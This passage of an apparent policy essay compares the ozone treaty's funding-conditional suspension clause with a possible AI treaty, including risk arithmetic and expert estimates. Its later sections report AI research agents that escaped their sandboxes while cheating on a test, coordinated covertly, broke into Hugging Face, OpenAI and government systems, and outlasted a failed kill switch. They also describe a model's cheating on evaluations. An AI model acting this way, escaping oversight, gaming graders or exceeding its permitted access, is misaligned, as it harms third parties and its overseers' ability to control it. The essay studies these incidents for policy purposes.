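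In other respects the clause is easier to use than the general law of suspension. A country need not prove a material breach or name the state responsible. This avoids a dispute the parties never settled, over whether contributions to the Fund were a legal obligation. The United States argued that they were not. Duval finds the opposite argument extremely strong, because under the London text the Fund "shall be financed" by contributions from the richer parties, while contributions from anyone else "shall be encouraged". In 1992 the parties failed to adopt a list of examples of non-compliance that included unpaid contributions, chiefly because they disagreed on this point. A notice under paragraph 6 does not require an answer, since the test is whether the financing was inadequate.

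The formula spread to other treaties. DeSombre describes the version in the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity as a step beyond the ozone treaty, prompted by the Fund's shortfalls, although its wording is very close to paragraph 5. The ozone clause is still in force, and a 2016 amendment extended it to hydrofluorocarbons, the greenhouse gases that replaced many CFCs.

### The arrears of 1994

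The Fund's most serious shortage came early. Governments had pledged $393 million for 1991 to 1994. By October 1994 the Fund had received $216 million and paid out only $25 million, according to Duval. Donors had delivered about 55% of what they had promised, and the Fund had spent about 12% of what it had received.

Officials blamed the delays on difficulties in approving projects as well as on late contributions, and the Fund was holding $191 million unspent. Even if every donor had paid on time, most factories would still have been waiting. Much of the missing money arrived later. Duval puts payments for 1991 to 1995 at around 88% of what was due, and Russia and other former communist states, whose economies had collapsed, owed much of the rest. Even so, developing countries suspected that the richer ones were not committed to the bargain.

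India threatened to leave the treaty unless the developed countries honoured their commitments. It did not use paragraph 6, which would have been of little use to it in 1994. The grace period still had five years to run, so India had no cuts to make and could not claim to be unable to make them. This is a weakness in the clause. Converting a factory takes years, so the money has to arrive well before the limits apply, but a notice is useful only after they apply.

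India stayed in the treaty, which would have been slow and expensive to leave. According to Duval, a party must wait four years after the treaty takes effect for it and then give a year's notice, so India could not have left before 1997. After leaving, it would have faced the ban on trade in CFCs and products containing them.

China made its compliance depend on donors' money but did not threaten to leave the treaty. In 1996 its environment agency reported that it was preparing a strategy to phase out the chemicals gradually but could not meet its commitments without more funding and technology. The government estimated that replacing CFCs in refrigerator production would cost $260 million. State planners meanwhile aimed to increase the number of refrigerators that used CFCs by 30%. At the parties' meetings from 1995 to 1997, other developing countries also warned that their cuts would come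 late unless the donors paid.

Late payment did not explain every complaint of too little money. In 1996 China applied for money to convert one halon plant while it was building others. This was legal, but the Fund would have been paying to reduce halon production that was still rising. The Executive Committee stopped funding such cases and refused to pay for closing plants built after mid-1995. A government that expects compensation for closing factories has a reason to build more first, and the grace period gave it time to do so. By the late 1990s China was making 90% of the world's halons, according to DeSombre.

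In 1999, while the parties were negotiating a new round of contributions, Malaysia said it would have to delay its CFC phase-out until it received more money. Later that year the parties agreed to put about $440 million of new money into the Fund for 2000 to 2002. The Executive Committee also promised China $150 million and India $82 million to close their CFC plants in stages, and it paid in yearly instalments after auditors checked that production had fallen. China stopped making CFCs for ordinary uses in 2007 and India in 2008, both ahead of the 2010 deadline.

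### A clause that no party is known to have used

No party is known to have given notice under paragraph 6. Duval, who wrote when the first limits were just taking effect, considers it the best option developing countries had, but cites no case of its use.

The timing explains part of this. When money was shortest, there were no cuts to suspend, and by the time the cuts began, the money was arriving more reliably. The ordinary non-compliance procedure was also mild. In 2002, the parties found that Bangladesh and Nigeria had exceeded their CFC limits. They agreed on a timetable of yearly reductions with each country and kept up its funding as long as it followed the timetable. A government that expected this treatment had little need for protection from the procedure. Giving notice would also have meant formally accusing the donors of failure while asking them for more money.

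Developing countries constantly used the idea in paragraph 5 as an argument. India, China and Malaysia all linked their cuts to funding without ever starting the procedure, and the Fund's size and rules changed while they were doing so. Nobody can tell how much of that change was due to the clause and how much to the fact that the ozone layer could not recover without China and India.

Because no party gave notice, nobody knows what "appropriate action" the parties would have taken or how long they would have tolerated extra production. Any estimate of the harm from a suspension has to rely on atmospheric chemistry and one large case of illegal production.

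### How long a tonne of CFCs lasts

CFC-11, which manufacturers used mainly to make foam, has an atmospheric lifetime of about 52 years, and CFC-12, a refrigerant, has a lifetime of about a century. The lifetime is the time it takes for a quantity to fall to about 37% of its starting amount. After t years, the fraction left is e^(−t/τ), where τ is the lifetime. Of a tonne of CFC-11 that escaped in 2000, about 380 kilograms will still be in the air in 2050, and of a tonne of CFC-12, about 610 kilograms. Foam also traps CFC-11 and may still be leaking it decades after the gas was made.

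The parties have ended over 99% of the production and consumption of the chemicals the treaty controls, according to the World Meteorological Organization. But levels of these chemicals in the Antarctic stratosphere, which peaked around 2000, have fallen only about a third of the way back to what they were before the ozone hole appeared.

Every four years WMO and UNEP publish an assessment of when the ozone layer will return to its 1980 state. The 2022 assessment gave about 2066 for the Antarctic, 2045 for the Arctic and 2040 for the rest of the world (WMO, *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*). By late 2026 only the executive summary of the next assessment was out, and the full report was due at the end of the year (US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion*, 2026). American researchers reporting on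 the 2026 ozone hole expected it to recover by the 2070s, a few years after the 2022 assessment's date for the Antarctic (The Pulse of NH, *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade*, 2026).

The size of the ozone hole in any one year is a poor measure of the harm done by delay. In 2025 the hole was the fifth smallest since 1992, but in September 2026 it reached about 27 million square kilometres, the largest in a decade, because the ring of cold winds around the pole was unusually strong. Paul Newman, who long led NASA's ozone research, said it would have been 3 to 5 million square kilometres larger if the chemicals had still been at their 2000 level. Weather can completely hide the effect of a few years' extra production, so scientists have to estimate that effect with models.

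Some of the remaining delay comes from a use of ozone-depleting chemicals that the treaty permits, rather than from late funding or broken rules. The treaty does not restrict chemicals that factories use up as ingredients in making others, because the parties assumed that only about 0.5% would leak. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, argue that emissions from this exempt use are delaying the ozone layer's recovery.

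### The CFC-11 that nobody reported

Every party had agreed to stop making CFC-11 by 2010, and its concentration in the air was falling steadily. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka, a NOAA chemist, and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that the fall had slowed. The simplest explanation was that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or roughly a quarter, after 2012. No government had reported any new production.

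In 2019 Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol and his colleagues compared pollution measured at air-monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan with wind records. They concluded that CFC-11 emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–17 than in 2008–12, with most of the increase coming from the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This increase accounted for at least 40 to 60% of the global rise. The stations could not detect emissions from most of the rest of the world, so the origin of the remainder is uncertain. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had also found Chinese foam makers who admitted to using CFC-11 because it was cheaper and worked better than the legal alternatives.

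The Chinese authorities inspected factories and prosecuted some producers, and emissions fell quickly. Montzka's group found that global emissions dropped by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to about 52,000 tonnes, close to their level before the rise. A separate group found that eastern China's emissions had also returned to their earlier level. However, the region's foams and other products might hold up to 112,000 tonnes more CFC-11 than before, which will leak out over the coming decades. An Associated Press story in Asharq Al-Awsat, *UN Says Ozone Layer Slowly Healing, Hole to Mend by 2066*, also reports that rogue emissions from part of China fell back to the level scientists expected.

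The 2022 assessment estimated the extra emissions between 2012 and 2019 at 120,000 to 440,000 tonnes. These emissions would delay the Antarctic ozone layer's recovery by about half a year to three years. The range is wide because nobody knows exactly how much gas the factories made or how much is still in the foam.

The episode was not a suspension, because the producers were breaking Chinese law and China's government had sent no notice and blamed no donor. But the damage to ozone depends on the quantity of gas emitted, whether or not it was legal, so the figures can serve as a rough guide to how much a suspension would have delayed recovery. China's CFC limit before its cuts began was about 58,000 tonnes a year. If it had suspended all its cuts for three years when it should have been using none, it would have added about 174,000 tonnes. On the 2022 figures, that would have delayed the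 ozone layer's recovery over the Antarctic by around a year. The calculation ignores differences between CFCs and assumes that all the gas eventually escapes, but the estimate would have to be many times too low for the delay to last decades.

The illegal production also shows one practical advantage of a notice. The factories raised their output from about 2012, but scientists did not announce the rise until 2018. A country that uses paragraph 6 tells the other parties at the start, so they can count the extra tonnes as they accumulate and decide when to pay.

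### Whether the harm was really incremental

The ozone layer eventually recovers even if its recovery is delayed by a year, but the harm is irreversible for people who develop skin cancer because of the delay. Ultraviolet light does much of its damage in childhood, and the cancer may appear half a century later, long after the state has resumed its cuts. Each extra tonne of CFCs may add only a little to the number of people who fall ill.

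That number depends heavily on how far the parties cut. In *Nature* in 1996, Harry Slaper and colleagues estimated future skin cancer rates in the United States and north-western Europe. With no limits, they expected the rate to quadruple by 2100, and with the 1987 treaty alone, which only halved CFC use in rich countries, to double. With the faster schedule of 1992, they expected a peak increase of almost 10% about sixty years after the ozone layer reached its thinnest point. UNEP's director, Inger Andersen, has said that the treaty saves two million people a year from skin cancer. That figure matches a 2013 projection of cases avoided each year by 2030, most of which would not have been fatal.

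Governments also cannot be certain in advance that ozone loss will grow in step with emissions. In 1985 British scientists reported a deep seasonal hole over Antarctica that no model had predicted. The models had left out reactions on the surface of ice clouds, which form only in extreme cold. These reactions make chlorine far more destructive. By 1990, Duval notes, the evidence showed ozone disappearing faster and over a wider area than the models had forecast. The governments that agreed to the conditional clause that year had less reason to expect gradual harm than they do now.

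The "world avoided" studies simulate what might have happened without the treaty. In 2009 Newman and colleagues ran a climate model in which the production of ozone-destroying chemicals grew by 3% a year. In the model, the world had lost 17% of its ozone by 2020 compared with 1980, and 67% by 2065. The polar holes lasted all year. In the 2060s, the summer sun over a city such as Washington would have burned fair skin in about five minutes.

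Over the tropics, by contrast, ozone in the lower stratosphere held steady in the simulation until the early 2050s and then fell almost to zero within about five years. Ozone loss elsewhere had changed air circulation and cooled the tropical stratosphere until it was cold enough for the reactions that cause the Antarctic hole. Tropical states have had the least to lose from ozone depletion so far, but they would have had less warning than other states.

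The simulation is an extreme case because it assumes that production would have grown for decades without any government reacting to the damage. People in mid-latitude cities would surely have demanded action long before 2065. But the gases have atmospheric lifetimes of fifty to a hundred years, so stopping production when the damage first appeared would still have left most of the gas in the air.

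How long a suspension under a conditional clause lasts therefore matters more than whether one happens. Sandip Dhomse of the University of Leeds and colleagues tested this in 2019 with the CFC-11 emissions. They found that about ten years of illegal production would have delayed the ozone hole's disappearance by a few years, while emissions continuing indefinitely at 67,000 tonnes a year would have delayed it by well over a decade. China's ceiling of 58,000 tonnes was not far below that, so one large country that suspended its cuts and never resumed them might have had a similar effect.

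Other developing countries would have had little reason to keep cutting their use while China did not, and their use would have grown. In the 1990s Jerry Mahlman of NOAA warned that a cheating rate of only 10% could keep CFC levels in the stratosphere from falling at all. A few years' delay after a missed payment was recoverable, though it would have caused some additional illness. An open-ended suspension would not have been, because it would have moved the world some way towards the one in Newman's simulation, and the chemicals would have stayed in the air for generations after the donors had paid.

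## Why resumed frontier AI development may do harm that cannot be undone

A few extra years of CFC production would have left gas in the air that eventually broke down. A few years of resumed frontier AI development could have longer-lasting effects. Researchers would know how to build more capable models, copies of those models might be circulating, and rival governments might have restarted programmes that they would be slow to stop. In the worst case, an AI system might be running that nobody could shut down. New methods and copied models already spread, while the concern about rival governments rests on precedents from arms control. Nobody has yet permanently lost control of an AI system, although in July 2026 a group of AI systems spent more than a week outside their developer's controls.

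### Methods and copies

When a government closes a data centre, the engineers still know what they learned there. Suppose a state suspends its limit for a year, and its engineers find a way to get the same performance from a tenth of the calculations. When the state returns to compliance, the large training runs stop, but the engineers still have the method, which improves every model they train below the compute threshold. For this reason, the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would restrict some research as well as training.

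Training methods also spread between rival developers. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and kept the training method secret. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well, and published a description of its training. Developers guard this knowledge closely. In 2026 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, spent eleven weeks studying how fast Anthropic's models were improving. Before METR published its findings, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful, saying it could speed up other developers, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

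Knowledge can fade, however. In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that designing nuclear weapons depends on judgement that designers pass on in person, so the skill could die out if a generation stopped using it. The United States later lost the ability to make Fogbank, a material in its warheads, and spent years recovering it. Running a training job across thousands of chips takes similar skill. But programmers record most AI methods as code, and two or three years of resumed work would improve the skill of those doing it. By contrast, suspending the CFC limits would have taught chemists little, because they had known how to make the gases since before the Second World War.

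A trained model is a file of numbers called weights, and a developer that publishes the file cannot get it back. In 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had put the weights on a public file-sharing network. Many developers now publish weights on purpose, as DeepSeek did with R1 and OpenAI did with gpt-oss-120B. Scher and colleagues estimate that training gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, five times the ceiling they propose. Developers also cannot count on safety training surviving publication. In 2023 Pranav Gade and colleagues removed it from one of Meta's published models for less than $200.

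A copied model does not improve by itself, though, so it becomes less dangerous as defences get better, and the largest models need costly chips to run. A suspending state could also train a model without publishing it, and the weights would then circulate only if someone stole them.

### Rivals that restart

Conditional suspension assumes that everyone stops again once the dispute is over, which the history of arms control gives some reason to doubt. Russia suspended its duties under the Conventional Armed Forces in Europe treaty in 2007, never resumed them, and withdrew in 2023. That year it also suspended New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, alleging that the United States was not complying. Finke notes that New START has since expired.

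Nuclear testing is a closer precedent for how rivals react. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain all stopped testing in late 1958. The Soviet Union resumed on 1 September 1961, and the United States followed two weeks later. In 1962 the nuclear powers set off 178 explosions, more than in any other year. The three governments agreed in 1963 to stop testing in the atmosphere, so a restarted race can end, but they kept testing underground for decades.

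AI development would probably be easier to restart than production of ozone-depleting chemicals. Companies under a training limit would keep many of their chips to run existing models, and unless inspectors controlled those chips, a rival could switch them back to training within days. A rival without a site would not wait long, since the fastest construction of a frontier data centre took around four months, according to Finke. After restarting, the rival's companies would hire staff, raise money and perhaps take the lead.

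Industry leaders already say they cannot stop alone. Scher and colleagues report that Elon Musk has linked his part in the race to a belief that it would happen without him. According to Finke, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both favoured a slower pace at the World Economic Forum in 2026 but worried about whether an international agreement was feasible. Still, the claim that AI rivals would restart rather than stop is conjecture, because no government has yet stopped.

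### Systems that acted without authorization

The best evidence about loss of control comes from OpenAI's own account of the July breach, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In May and June, the company was training research models that it did not plan to release. It ran them as agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer, and kept most of them on isolated virtual machines with no internet access. The agents could reach one shared service, a store of software packages. They began leaving messages for one another there and found a flaw that let them send requests to the internet through it.

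In July OpenAI tested the agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which agents must break into software to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of these tasks, which made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board during the breach. Agents stuck on them looked for answers elsewhere. On 10 July one found Hugging Face passwords and keys that users had exposed online. By 12 July agents had administrator-level access to several of Hugging Face's computer clusters. Most already had the right answer, but some kept attacking because they had read that the grader also checked how an agent had found it. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so the agents gained nothing by continuing.

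They then attacked OpenAI, and by 19 July had gained full administrator access to one of its research clusters. A security alert that day led staff to discover what was happening. In late May, one team had noticed an agent using the message board and the internet, but the staff who dealt with a related outage in early July did not understand its significance.

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and gave reasons to think it could have prevented the breach. The tests had run without the safeguards that protect its public products, and when OpenAI later repeated them with the production set-up, the tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. If its monitoring system had been running, it would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. Outsiders have checked only part of this. METR and Redwood Research, a group that studies how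 to control AI systems, published a 91-page analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period leaves out most of the attack on OpenAI itself.

A smaller incident tested the improved defences on 20 September, when a research model got round network filters and contacted a public chatbot. Monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic "kill switch" failed, and the run continued for two and a half hours until engineers stopped it by hand, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security*.

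OpenAI resumed training its most capable models on 1 October after an 11-day pause, The Tribune reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its new defences. They found more ways out, which the company says it has closed. Later in October, METR and Redwood said that a pilot review earlier in the year had found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. They had not verified OpenAI's repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

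Agents also reached government systems. They took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, and posted it elsewhere without being told to. At the Department of Education they found developer keys but gathered only public data, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026). Transluce, a laboratory that evaluates AI, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack one of the department's sites, which OpenAI has not confirmed. The Insider reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI атаковали сайт Минобразования США* that Transluce had found further traces at the Justice and Commerce departments and on the sites of five American states, but could not link all of them to OpenAI.

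These cases suggest that a state which resumes frontier training puts itself at risk early. An agent that gets past its controls starts inside its developer's network, and in July one reached the developer's cluster and an American company. Other countries are also at risk. Australia had no part in training OpenAI's agents, but they got into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance, and opened non-public files. OpenAI took 84 days to tell the Australian agency.

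The harm so far has been slight compared with the number of incidents. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for Axios that in September OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Most had caused no real-world harm, and some came from tests in which companies push models to misbehave. Disclosure is slow. According to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026), the security company Manifold listed 59 publicly reported cases of agents taking harmful actions that their operators had not intended, and the median delay before disclosure was 70 days.

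In every publicly known case, people could still shut the system down. The July agents were trying to cheat on a test, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that they had a plan to survive or take power. A permanent loss of control therefore remains conjecture. The incidents do show that agents can defeat technical barriers their developers trusted, cooperate without permission, and continue for days before anyone responsible understands what is happening.

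### Two ways to count the harm

For an activity that does incremental harm, the total is roughly the yearly harm multiplied by the number of years:

harm = d × T

where d is the harm done by one year of the activity and T is the length of the suspension in years. When the state resumes compliance, T stops growing but the harm already done remains, so each month by which a payment arrives sooner saves a month's worth.

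Catastrophic risk needs a different formula. Let h be the hazard, the chance that resumed development causes a catastrophe in any one year. The chance of getting through a year safely is 1 − h. If the hazard is the same every year, the chance of getting through T years is (1 − h) multiplied by itself T times, so

chance of catastrophe = 1 − (1 − h)^T

If the chance of catastrophe is 2% a year, an illustrative figure, the chance over a three-year suspension is 1 − 0.98³, or 5.9%.

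That is almost the same as three times 2%, so for small hazards the risk also grows roughly in proportion to time. The two models differ in what later compliance can repair. If three years pass without catastrophe, the state returns to compliance with no harm to repair, and if a catastrophe has occurred, compliance cannot repair it. In the ozone case, the parties can measure the damage after a suspension and charge it to someone, but in the AI case there is either no damage to charge for or nobody able to collect.

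Governments would also learn very little from a suspension that ends safely. If the hazard were 2% a year, about 94 out of 100 three-year suspensions would end well, and if it were 0.1%, more than 99 would. A government that had suspended the restraints once without incident could not tell which hazard it had faced, but it would probably feel reassured and be more willing to suspend them again.

The formula assumes that the hazard returns to zero as soon as compliance resumes. New methods, published weights and restarted rivals would all keep it above zero. If they left a hazard of only 0.5% a year for the next twenty years, the chance of catastrophe over the whole period would be 14.9%, and more than half of the danger would come after the money had arrived and the state had resumed compliance. The numbers are invented, but they suggest that the drafters of an AI treaty should worry at least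 as much about what a state publishes or sets off during a suspension as about how long the suspension lasts.

### The value of waiting

Economists have a standard argument for extra caution about irreversible steps, which Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, set out in 1974. Henry called it the irreversibility effect. If a decision-maker will know more later, they can use that knowledge to change course only if the earlier action can be undone. Someone who simply averages the possible outcomes today will miss this and act too soon.

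A planner can build a dam in a valley this year or next. The dam would bring in 10 million a year for two years. There is a 10% chance that the valley contains something worth 150 million that the dam would destroy, and a survey will show within a year whether it does. Building now earns 20 million and risks an average loss of 15 million, for a net gain of 5 million. Waiting for the survey is better, because it gives a 90% chance of building safely and earning 10 million in the second year, which is worth 9 million on average. But if the planner could remove the dam and restore the valley at no cost after a bad survey, building at once would be worth 19 million on average.

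A short suspension of ozone limits does harm that can mostly be undone, but resuming frontier AI development may do permanent harm. Restraint under the treaty could give researchers time to find out whether they can control more capable systems, and a state that resumed training early would be acting before it knew.

Waiting is not always better. If the dam earned 30 million a year, building now would be worth 45 million and waiting 27 million, so the planner should build. The case for waiting also depends on learning something in the meantime. Some AI researchers think that they can learn to control very capable systems only by working with them, and if they are right, they would learn less during a period of restraint than the example assumes.

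Waiting can also cause permanent losses. Charles Kolstad observed in 1996 that a society cannot recover the money it sinks into cutting greenhouse gas emissions if the problem turns out to be mild. For a disadvantaged party, the equivalent would be years of lost growth or an industry that never got started. The party accepted those losses in return for payments, so if the payments stop, it has less reason to keep waiting. The irreversibility effect is a further reason against resuming, but it does not settle the matter on its own.

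### How much can change during a suspension

The hazard may also rise while the suspension lasts, because AI systems are improving quickly. METR measures progress by the length of task a model can complete, defined as the time a skilled person would need. On its original chart, that length doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Estimates vary with the period covered. In January 2026, METR itself estimated a doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024 and 196 days for the whole series since 2019.

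If task length doubled every four months, it would double nine times during a three-year suspension, a 512-fold increase. If it doubled every 196 days, the increase would be nearly fifty-fold, from between five and six doublings. Extrapolating that far is unreliable, and one state working alone might not keep up the pace of the whole industry. Even so, the parties to the ozone treaty could reasonably wait until their next annual meeting to discuss a notice of difficulty, but under an AI treaty with the same calendar, task length might double three times before anyone discussed the notice.

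If the yearly chance of catastrophe rose with capability, most of the risk would come in the later years. If it were 1%, 2% and 4% in successive years, the total chance would be 6.9%, close to the total for a steady 2% a year. But a payment that ended the suspension after one year would limit the total to 1%.

Progress on these measures has become hard to judge. In June METR (2026) reported that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated the model's cheating, which it had detected more often than in any other public model it had tested in the same way. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, found that the skills useful for AI research were improving quickly and becoming harder to measure. Models did much worse on some tasks that call for judgement. When METR asked them to design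 new tests for AI systems, its staff considered none of the tests useful, Newsroom America reported.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that these charts badly overstate what AI can do. He says that benchmarks favour tasks with a clear right answer, and that data from inside OpenAI and Google show models managing much shorter tasks in real work. From June to October 2026, the length of the tasks that OpenAI's systems completed 80% of the time in the company's own work grew far more slowly than METR's trend would predict. Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, because it had not released comparable detail.

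METR's study of Anthropic points the other way. It found that by October 2026 the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, though Infobae also reports METR's warnings that this share is very uncertain and that its index, which covers easily checked tasks, may exaggerate the gain. Zvi, a commentator who thinks catastrophe likely, writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human help, less than a year away. That extrapolation depends on the trend continuing. METR saw no major obstacle to progress over the next twelve months, but it had little confidence in that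 conclusion, and readers cannot check it because Anthropic removed so much of the evidence.

### What experts think the risk is

The 2% hazard is an illustration. Nobody can measure the frequency of something that has never happened, so estimates come from asking people. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. About 2,800 answered, around 15% of those invited. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of AI able to outperform people at every task would be extremely bad, for instance human extinction. Scher and colleagues cite the survey's finding that 38% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more. The answers varied with the wording of the question, and the researchers who replied may have been more or less worried than those who did not.

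Some prominent people in AI have given higher estimates. In 2023 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, put the probability of a catastrophic outcome at 20%, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10 to 25%, according to Scher and colleagues. Both are personal judgements with no published calculation behind them.

The lowest well-known estimate came from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Over several months, specialists and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, tried to persuade one another. The median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The debate barely narrowed the gap. Both groups had also thought it unlikely that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical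 Olympiad by 2025, which it did in July of that year. That casts doubt on their forecasts of AI progress, though not directly on their estimates of extinction risk.

Turning these figures into a yearly hazard requires knowing the period each one covers, which Bengio did not give and many such estimates leave out. The table assumes ten years for his figure and twenty for the 10% that Scher and colleagues say many experts accept.

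| Estimate | Period | Yearly hazard | Chance over a three-year suspension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (Bengio) | 10 years, assumed | 2.2% | 6.5% |
| 10% (Scher and colleagues' figure for many experts) | 20 years, assumed | 0.5% | 1.6% |
| 0.38% (median superforecaster, extinction only) | 2022 to 2100 | 0.005% | 0.015% |

The highest result is more than 400 times the lowest, so the estimates are too far apart to show how dangerous a suspension would be. They also cover AI development by everyone, and one state's resumption would account for only part of it. But even the middle row would be a very large risk to take over a late payment. A three-year suspension of one large country's CFC cuts, by contrast, would almost certainly have caused damage, but only a limited amount.

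Some sceptics reject the catastrophe model. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists then at Princeton, argued that AI will change society over decades because organisations adopt new tools slowly. They expect people to be able to control AI with familiar safeguards, such as monitoring and restricted permissions, and to have time to correct mistakes. Harm from a suspension would then be closer to d × T. The July breach partly supports them, because OpenAI says ordinary monitoring would have caught it early. But it also exposes a weakness in their view, because the monitoring was not switched on.

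Harm that arrives gradually can still be irreversible. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in 2025 that people might lose influence step by step as companies and governments came to rely on AI for work and decisions, even if no AI system escaped. Each step might be easy to reverse on its own, but the whole process would not be, because the institutions that could reverse it would also depend on AI. In that case, a state that suspended its restraints would add to the loss, and returning to compliance would end its contribution without restoring the influence people had already lost.

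### States that start from behind

The danger a suspension adds also depends on which state suspends. A state whose best models are two years old could train new ones for some time before surpassing those that already exist elsewhere. A new model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1 would exceed Scher and colleagues' compute ceiling without giving the world a new capability.

China is the closest follower of the United States. The seven-month American lead that Finke uses comes from a 2026 analysis by Luke Emberson of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field. Scher and colleagues think that an American pause would last around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries would last perhaps a couple of years before the next developer did. If a treaty had frozen the frontier and China suspended its restraints for three years, developing at its present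 pace, it would spend seven months catching up and 29 months beyond the frontier. At an annual hazard of 2%, the chance of catastrophe over those 29 months would be 4.8%. A state two years behind would spend one year beyond the frontier, with a 2% chance of catastrophe. A state three years behind would add no risk under this calculation.

These estimates may understate how hard it is to catch up, because they measure how fast followers copy a leader that keeps moving. Once a follower reaches a frontier that has stopped advancing, it has nobody left to copy. But a state need not start from its own models. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best models with published weights trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average, at least on benchmarks. OpenAI said in August 2026 that open-source models would soon match the abilities that its agents had used in July. A government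 with enough chips could download such a model and begin a few months behind the leaders, even if its own laboratories had never come close. For the poorest states, the shortage of chips would remain the main barrier.

The danger depends on safeguards as well as capability. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running without safeguards that OpenAI already had, and the company found that those safeguards made a hundredfold difference. A state that resumed training during a dispute, with less money than promised and no help from foreign safety teams, might run a less capable model more dangerously. A lagging state's first months of resumed training are therefore not necessarily safe, but a catastrophe is less likely then than after it reaches the frontier.

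## Whether a threat to resume a self-endangering activity can be believed

A right to suspend gives a disadvantaged party leverage only if the advantaged party expects the other to use it. The advantaged party has reason to doubt this when suspension would expose both of them to a catastrophe. It may conclude that no sensible government would risk its own people's lives over a late payment, and so it may stop paying.

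### A model of the threat

A small model with invented numbers shows when that doubt is justified. If the disadvantaged party resumes the restrained activity, it gains g in output, prestige or security. The advantaged party can prevent that resumption by keeping its promise, which lowers its own payoff by c. Resuming leads to a catastrophe with probability p, and each party then loses L.

The disadvantaged party comes out ahead by resuming only if its expected loss, pL, is smaller than g. The advantaged party prefers paying to running the risk only if pL is larger than c. The threat works only if both conditions hold:

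c < pL < g

Suppose g = 5, c = 2 and L = 1,000. The threat then works only if p is between 0.2% and 0.5%. At 0.1%, the expected loss is 1, so the advantaged party would rather accept the risk than pay 2. At 0.3%, the expected loss is 3, so the disadvantaged party still gains by resuming and the advantaged party is better off paying. At 2%, the expected loss is 20, four times what the disadvantaged party would gain by resuming. Both governments can calculate this, so the advantaged party can stop paying without expecting the other to resume.

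The range of probabilities at which the threat works shrinks as the catastrophe gets worse. If L were 10,000, the threat would work only at probabilities between 0.02% and 0.05%. Expert estimates of AI risk imply a probability of about 0.015%, 1.6% or 6.5% over a three-year suspension, and none of these falls inside either range. If the loss from keeping the promise exceeds the other side's gain from resuming, the threat does not work at any probability.

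The disadvantaged party must also have wanted the bargain. If the payment is worth 2 to it, below 0.3% it would do better to refuse the treaty and continue the activity. That leaves only the range from 0.3% to 0.5%, although technology may be worth more to the recipient than the giver loses by sharing it.

Shortening the suspension does not help much, because it reduces the gain as well as the danger. If a new industry takes years to earn anything, a short suspension is worse than a long one, because the danger comes before the earnings.

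### Believing, or pretending, that the danger is small

In the model, the threat works only if the disadvantaged government puts the risk below 0.5% and the advantaged government puts it above 0.2%. If the disadvantaged government thinks the risk is 0.1% and the advantaged one thinks it is 5%, the threat is both believable and frightening. So when the risk really is high, the threat works only if the government making it believes the risk is low, or pretends to.

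A government in a dispute has an incentive to sound sceptical of the danger, promote scientists who play down the risk and neglect research that might show otherwise, because this makes its threat to resume more believable. After a few years, its officials may come to believe that the risk is small. The advantaged party, by contrast, gains by sharing evidence of the danger, which is good for safety but removes the other side's leverage.

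A government that signed a treaty to prevent loss of control over AI would find this pretence awkward. It could reply that it had signed for the money, which would be easier to believe if the treaty's members had never agreed on why they wanted the limit.

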